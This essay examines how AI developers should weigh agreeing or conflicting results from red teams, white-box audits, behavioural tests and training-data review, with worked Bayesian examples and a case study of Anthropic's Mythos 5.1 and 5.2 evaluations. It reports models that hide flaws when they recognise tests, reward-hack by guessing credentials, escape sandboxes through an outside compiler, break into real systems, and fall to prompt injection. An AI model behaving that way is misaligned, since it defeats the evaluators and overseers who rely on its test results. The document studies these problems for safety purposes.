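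Behavioural evidence showed that something was wrong, and the training data explained the flaw and made it possible to fix. But the flaw appeared in a fifth of the transcripts, so it was far easier to notice than a preference for one country's interests. Although the investigator agents had seen it repeatedly, the researchers identified it only when they searched the transcripts for behaviour they had not planted.

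## What agreement and disagreement between methods should do to confidence

A developer deciding whether to release a model has only the evaluators' reports to go on, so it needs to know how much a clean report should lower its estimate of the danger. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 similar models have one flaw each, half of them easy for red teams to find and half hard, and that evaluators never raise false alarms. A red team that misses 40% of flaws would pass 80 flawed models and all 800 sound ones, so the chance that a model it passed is flawed would be 80 / 880, or 9.1%.

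| Clean reports from | Joint miss rate | Flawed models that pass | Chance that a passed model is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One red team | 0.40 | 80 | 9.1% |
| Two red teams | 0.25 | 50 | 5.9% |
| Two teams with unrelated misses | 0.16 | 32 | 3.8% |
| Red team and mirror-image method | 0.07 | 14 | 1.7% |

If two red teams find no flaw, a developer who multiplied their miss rates as if they were independent would put the chance of a flaw at 3.8%, when it is 5.9%. The relative error grows with the number of teams. With six teams, the developer would get 0.1% instead of 1.4%.

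The 20% starting point is invented, and nobody knows the right figure for a commercial model. People who disagree about it can still use the same evidence, because clean reports multiply the odds of a flaw by the joint miss rate:

odds of a flaw after clean reports = odds before × joint miss rate

Someone who initially gave a flaw a 50% chance would lower that to 20% after two clean red-team reports, and to 6.5% after clean reports from the mixed pair.

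False alarms have little effect on the confidence that clean reports justify. If each red team also reports a flaw in 10% of sound models, and these errors are unrelated, 648 sound models pass both teams, and the chance that a model passing both is flawed rises from 5.9% to 7.2%. But false alarms largely determine how likely a reported model is to be flawed. One red team would report 120 of the flawed models and 80 of the sound ones, so a model it reports has a 60% chance of being flawed. Two red teams would both report 90 flawed models. If their false alarms are unrelated, they would both report only eight sound models, and a model reported by both has a 92% chance of being flawed. If the same harmless habit always sets off both teams, as odd habits did with different methods in the sandbagging game, they would both report 80 sound models, and that chance is only 53%. The second alarm then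 lowers confidence that the model is flawed, because it was certain to follow the first if the model was sound but only 75% likely to if the model was flawed.

### Does varied evidence confirm more?

The idea behind mixing methods is a case of the variety-of-evidence thesis in philosophy of science, which holds that more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal (*The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*). Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, compared several ways to confirm a hypothesis with instruments that may be unreliable, such as repeating a measurement, testing different consequences of the hypothesis and calibrating the instrument. In a related paper, Hartmann and Bovens (2001) showed that one instrument can confirm a hypothesis more strongly than several independent ones.

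In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or produces random results, and the user does not know which. Suppose an auditor has a new interpretability tool with a 20% chance of working on this kind of AI model. If the tool does not work, each use reports a flaw with probability 0.1, whether or not the AI model is flawed. The auditor runs the tool twice, and it reports a flaw both times. The probability of this is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208 if the AI model is flawed, and 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 if it is sound. If the auditor initially thought a flaw was 20% likely, it is now 87% likely.

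If the auditor instead gets one alarm from each of two different tools, each with its own 20% chance of working, the probability of both alarms is 0.28² = 0.078 with a flaw and 0.08² = 0.0064 without one. A flaw is then only 75% likely. A useless tool would raise two alarms in a row only 1% of the time, so two alarms from one tool raise the chance that it works from 20% to 83%. Two alarms from different tools raise that chance to only 54% for each tool.

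If r is the chance that a tool works and a is the chance that a useless tool raises an alarm, two alarms multiply the odds of a flaw by

- one tool used twice: (r + (1 − r)a²) / ((1 − r)a²)
- two different tools: ((r + (1 − r)a) / ((1 − r)a))²

The first expression is larger exactly when (1 − r)(1 − a) is more than one half. A single source therefore gives stronger evidence when tools probably don't work and useless ones rarely raise alarms. Many interpretability tools may fit that description, so the counterexample could apply to AI audits. However, it assumes that a useless tool gives a new random answer each time it is used.

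Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, showed that the thesis holds again if unreliable sources are systematically biased instead of random. If a useless tool always raises an alarm on some models and never on others, running it again adds no information. In the example, two alarms from one tool would make a flaw 47% likely, the same as one alarm, while alarms from two different tools would still make it 75% likely.

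This often describes an AI evaluation better. A probe that reacts to double negatives will react to them every time. An investigator agent varies more between runs, so repeated findings by the same agent carry some extra weight. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* reports that the thesis can fail however likely the sources are to be reliable, so a developer cannot rule out exceptions by choosing good methods. Sources can also be partly dependent. If two auditors share a technique that either works on this model or doesn't, but their errors are otherwise random and independent, two alarms from them are as strong evidence as two from the same random tool.

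*Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that both models treat an unreliable instrument as one that provides no information, and it proposes a different account of reliability. A red team that misses 40% of flaws is still useful, and its weaknesses are mostly about which flaws it finds. For such methods, the joint miss rate is a better guide than the chance that the method "works".

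The counterexample is also much weaker for clean reports, which developers usually rely on when releasing a model. A useless tool that rarely raises alarms nearly always gives a clean report, so a second clean report from the same tool is poor evidence that the tool works. In the example, the chance of a flaw is 16% after two clean reports from one tool and 13% after one clean report from each of two tools. Two clean reports from one tool would be stronger evidence only if useless tools raised alarms on more than half of all models.

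Calibration can replace some of this guesswork. If the tool first finds the planted flaw in a model organism, the chance that it works rises from 20% to 71%. A single alarm on the audited model then makes a flaw 87% likely, the same as two alarms from an untested tool. But a tool that always raises an alarm would also pass this test, so the auditor should try it on a sound model as well. A tool that gives the same result for every model would fail one of the two tests. *AuditBench* has no sound models, so it can't provide the second test.

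### Arguments with more than one leg

Engineers who must justify a claim that a system is safe sometimes build two separate arguments for it, called legs. For a reactor's protection program, one leg might use a long series of tests without failures and the other a mathematical verification of the code. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2003), in *Multi-Legged Arguments*, examined how such diversity affects confidence. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, tried to quantify how much confidence a verification leg would add to a leg based on statistical testing. Like Bovens and Hartmann, they used a Bayesian network, a diagram of which uncertain facts depend on which others, with a probability for each.

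Every leg has assumptions as well as evidence, and Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright argue in *Confidence* that confidence in a claim depends on doubts about both. Suppose a leg establishes its claim if its assumption is true and shows nothing otherwise, and each assumption has a 10% chance of being false. With two legs, the chance that the claim has no support is 1% if their assumptions are independent, but 10% if they share the same assumption, however different their evidence looks. If the assumptions differ but the second is false half of the time when the first is, the chance is 5%.

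Two methods can use different evidence but share an assumption, or use the same evidence but rely on different assumptions. Scores from a fixed set of questions are very different evidence from a red team's record of failed attacks, but drawing conclusions from either may require assuming that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Conversely, two auditors could read the same transcripts, one counting the model's decisions and the other studying its stated reasons. Only the second would need to assume that the model states its real reasons.

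A second line of evidence can lower confidence in a claim even when it supports that claim. Suppose that, of 1,000 models, 800 are sound, 150 have a flaw they show openly, and 50 have a flaw they hide whenever they recognise a test. A red team finds 90% of the open flaws and none of the hidden ones. It passes 865 models, of which 65 are flawed, so a model that passes has a 7.5% chance of being flawed, down from 20% before the test.

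The developer then runs a long behavioural test, and the model makes no mistakes. Half of the sound models would manage that, as would all 50 of the models that hide a flaw, but none of the openly flawed ones would. The test alone would be reassuring, because only 50 of the 450 models with perfect records are flawed, or 11.1%. After the clean red-team report, however, the same result raises the chance of a flaw from 7.5% to 11.1%. The red team had already ruled out most of the open flaws, and a perfect record is twice as likely from a model that hides a flaw as from a sound one. This is how a cleaner result could increase concern, as METR warned. A white-box audit that found half of the flaws of both kinds would have been a much better second method, since a clean report from it would have lowered the chance to 3.9%.

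Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the company's models are very unlikely to have unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment, meaning goals that conflict with the developer's. Four narrower claims support this. Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely, and experience with training processes designed to be adversarial suggests that it is somewhat unlikely. The training of these particular models is somewhat unlikely to have produced it, and Anthropic's alignment assessment suggests that it is unlikely to be present.

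The conclusion, "very unlikely", is stronger than any of the four claims supporting it, which is reasonable only if those claims would not all fail together. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed misalignment in them, which depends partly on the same kinds of evaluation used to assess the new models. Suppose the starting chance is 20% and each claim alone would halve the odds. Four independent claims would leave 1.5%, but if they were worth only two independent claims, they would leave 5.9%. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes, which could weaken the evidence from both the earlier models and the new ones.

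In November 2026, Anthropic updated the argument for Claude Mythos 5.2. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic accepted that the model's greater abilities weakened the part of the argument based on the alignment assessment, but kept its conclusion because it considered the other parts sufficient. thezvi agrees with the conclusion for now, but worries that repeated small updates could keep an old argument in use after it has stopped being credible. Losing one part of the argument matters little unless the others have the same weakness.

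### Four ways to combine reports

Imperfect methods will often disagree, so developers need a rule for what to do when that happens. Suppose a developer uses four methods, each of which misses 40% of flaws independently of the others. All four will find the flaw in only 13% of flawed models, and all four will miss it in about 3%, so their results will conflict on the remaining 84%. Disagreement therefore does not by itself show that one of the methods is faulty.

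The table compares possible rules for 1,000 models of which 200 are flawed.

| Rule for reporting a flaw | Flawed models missed | Sound models flagged | Chance that a flagged model is flawed | Chance that a passed model is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 2.6% | 34.4% | 41% | 1.0% |
| At least two alarms | 17.9% | 5.2% | 80% | 4.5% |
| Majority (at least three) | 52.5% | 0.4% | 97% | 11.6% |
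| Any alarm, then follow-up | 12.3% | 1.7% | 93% | 3.0% |

Acting on any alarm misses the fewest flaws, but all four methods pass a sound model only 0.9⁴ = 65.6% of the time. The developer would withhold more than a third of its sound models and would probably start ignoring alarms. A majority vote misses more flaws than any of the four methods does alone.

These figures change when the methods' errors overlap. If all four reports came from red teams, acting on any alarm would miss 12% of flaws instead of 2.6%. If one harmless habit set off all four methods in the same 10% of sound models, acting on any alarm would flag only that 10%, but a majority vote would also flag 10% instead of 0.4%.

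Weighted pooling accounts for how good each method is. For each of the four methods, an alarm multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, and a clean report multiplies them by 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44. One alarm and three clean reports therefore lower the odds from 0.25 (a 20% chance) to 0.13 (11.6%). But this calculation treats the three clean reports as independent. If the methods behind them always miss the same flaws, the three reports should count as one, and the chance would be 40%. Pooling can therefore let several clean reports from methods with the same blind spot outweigh an alarm from the only method that could detect the flaw.

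To do better, the developer would need the probability of every combination of reports, both for flawed models and for sound ones. Four methods can produce 16 combinations for each kind of model, and *AuditBench* is far too small to estimate these probabilities.

The weights also show that some alarms should never be put to a vote among the methods. A red team that finds a working attack can demonstrate it, so its false-alarm rate may be close to zero. If that rate is one in a thousand, an alarm multiplies the odds of a flaw by 600, and a flaw is still 93% likely even if the other three methods all give clean reports. An unusual feature in a sparse autoencoder deserves much less weight, because sound models often have such features too.

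The last row of the table shows the results if the developer investigates every alarm, assuming that investigation confirms 90% of real flaws and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms. This rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than the two-alarm rule, but the developer has to investigate 470 of the 1,000 models. The rule also works less well if whatever caused a false alarm also misleads the investigators.

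A developer who wants to release a model may accept the first harmless explanation of an alarm and stop investigating too early. A good explanation predicts something the auditors have not yet checked. If they think double negatives are triggering a deception probe, for example, they can rewrite the text without double negatives and see whether the scores fall. If the scores stay high, the alarm is still evidence of a possible flaw. Writing down in advance which result would clear the model makes it harder to explain away a real flaw.

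### How Anthropic weighed conflicting findings

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which it also released with stricter safeguards as Claude Fable 5.1. The evaluations used all four families of methods, and Anthropic ran most of them itself.

| Method | What it covered | Who carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural testing | Fixed tests, automated audits, dangerous abilities | Mostly Anthropic; METR and other outside testers for some |
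| Adversarial red-teaming | Hidden instructions in material the model reads | Gray Swan, an AI security company, and Anthropic |
| White-box auditing | Signs in the activations of test recognition and deliberate falsehood | Anthropic |
| Training-data analysis | Cheating and awareness of graders during training | Anthropic, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a rater |

The training review examined both the model's behavior during training and what the exercises rewarded, so this one method identified both the problem and its likely cause. Anthropic found that some computer-use exercises had rewarded the model for guessing passwords and other credentials, and that related cheating had spread to other exercises. It removed the faulty exercises from later training runs.

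Some results conflicted. An outside partner tested the model in a sandbox but let it send code to an outside compiler. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files it should not have been able to reach. The partner then searched earlier results and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its own evaluations, caught this case and more serious ones in which its models broke into real systems during hacking tests.

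The partner's test was also behavioural but put the model in a situation that Anthropic had not, so this is not evidence that a different method was needed. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity because the model did not hide its actions and changed nothing outside the evaluation. Anthropic still added measures of sandbox escape to its own audit. Because of the more serious cases, it also raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

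Anthropic discounted an alarm in a different way when it tested whether the model could run a covert influence campaign. A version with reduced safety training scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two scenarios, within the range for a threshold of dangerous ability. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the scores were too close to the maximum for the test to separate models near the threshold. Both reasons justify giving the alarm less weight, but neither is evidence that the model is below the threshold, since a model far above it would also score near the maximum. Anthropic said it was continuing to strengthen its safeguards while it developed a better test.

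The clearest example of a follow-up is on prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. On a set of 1,804 known attacks, Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model. Attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against it and 4.8% of the time against Opus 5. But when Gray Swan used an attacking program that learns from its attempts, 9.26% of attempts on coding tasks succeeded against Fable 5.1 and only 2.68% against Opus 5.

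Anthropic traced this difference to a safety filter that passes suspicious requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The older model had answered 95% of the requests, and no attack succeeded on the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The explanation is plausible, but the 369 were not a random sample. The filter had left Fable 5.1 the requests that looked least like hacking, and the attacks in those may have been easier to resist. People who use Fable 5.1 also get the older model's answers, so Anthropic learned what to repair, but the explanation did not make the product safer.

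White-box findings can change how much confidence a clean behavioural test justifies without contradicting its result. Anthropic found signs in the activations that Mythos 5.1 sometimes recognised tests without saying so. Suppose a flawed model has a 30% chance of recognising a test and hiding its flaw, and the test otherwise misses 40% of flaws. The miss rate is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, and a clean result leaves a 12.7% chance of a flaw, compared with 9.1% if the miss rate were 40%. A developer who counted each method's result as one vote would overlook this.

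Anthropic explained its decisions in these cases without estimating how often each method misses flaws or raises false alarms. An outsider can check the reasons but not how heavily Anthropic weighed them. Some evidence is also missing. Anthropic asked an older model, Claude Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the alignment assessment with the company's internal discussions. The model found no material misrepresentation, but noted that the draft omitted two further observations related to the sandbox incident. Anthropic replied that it could not describe them without the outside partners' permission, and that it considered them less concerning.

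OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes in general terms what fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing can each reveal and where each falls short. When methods disagree, evaluators need this information, preferably as miss rates and false-alarm rates on the same flaws, to decide how much weight to give each result.

Results for Anthropic's next Mythos model were hard to interpret for the same reason. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of cases, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected it was being tested. The lower rate could reflect better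 behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both. Anthropic therefore also draws on monitoring, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability research.

Agreement from an outside evaluator is worth less when the evaluator depends on the developer's data. Anthropic described METR's findings on Mythos 5.1 as consistent with its own judgment of how much the model speeds up AI research. According to thezvi, METR's assessment of Mythos 5.2 included results that Anthropic had reported to it, so any agreement between the two was not fully independent. METR also estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3, while Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 did not reach its threshold of 2. METR's estimate was for a later internal model, which may explain some of the difference. Still, thezvi objected that 32 of 100 recalculations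 of the estimate came out at 2 or more, too many to rule out that Anthropic had reached the threshold. The day after the release, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.
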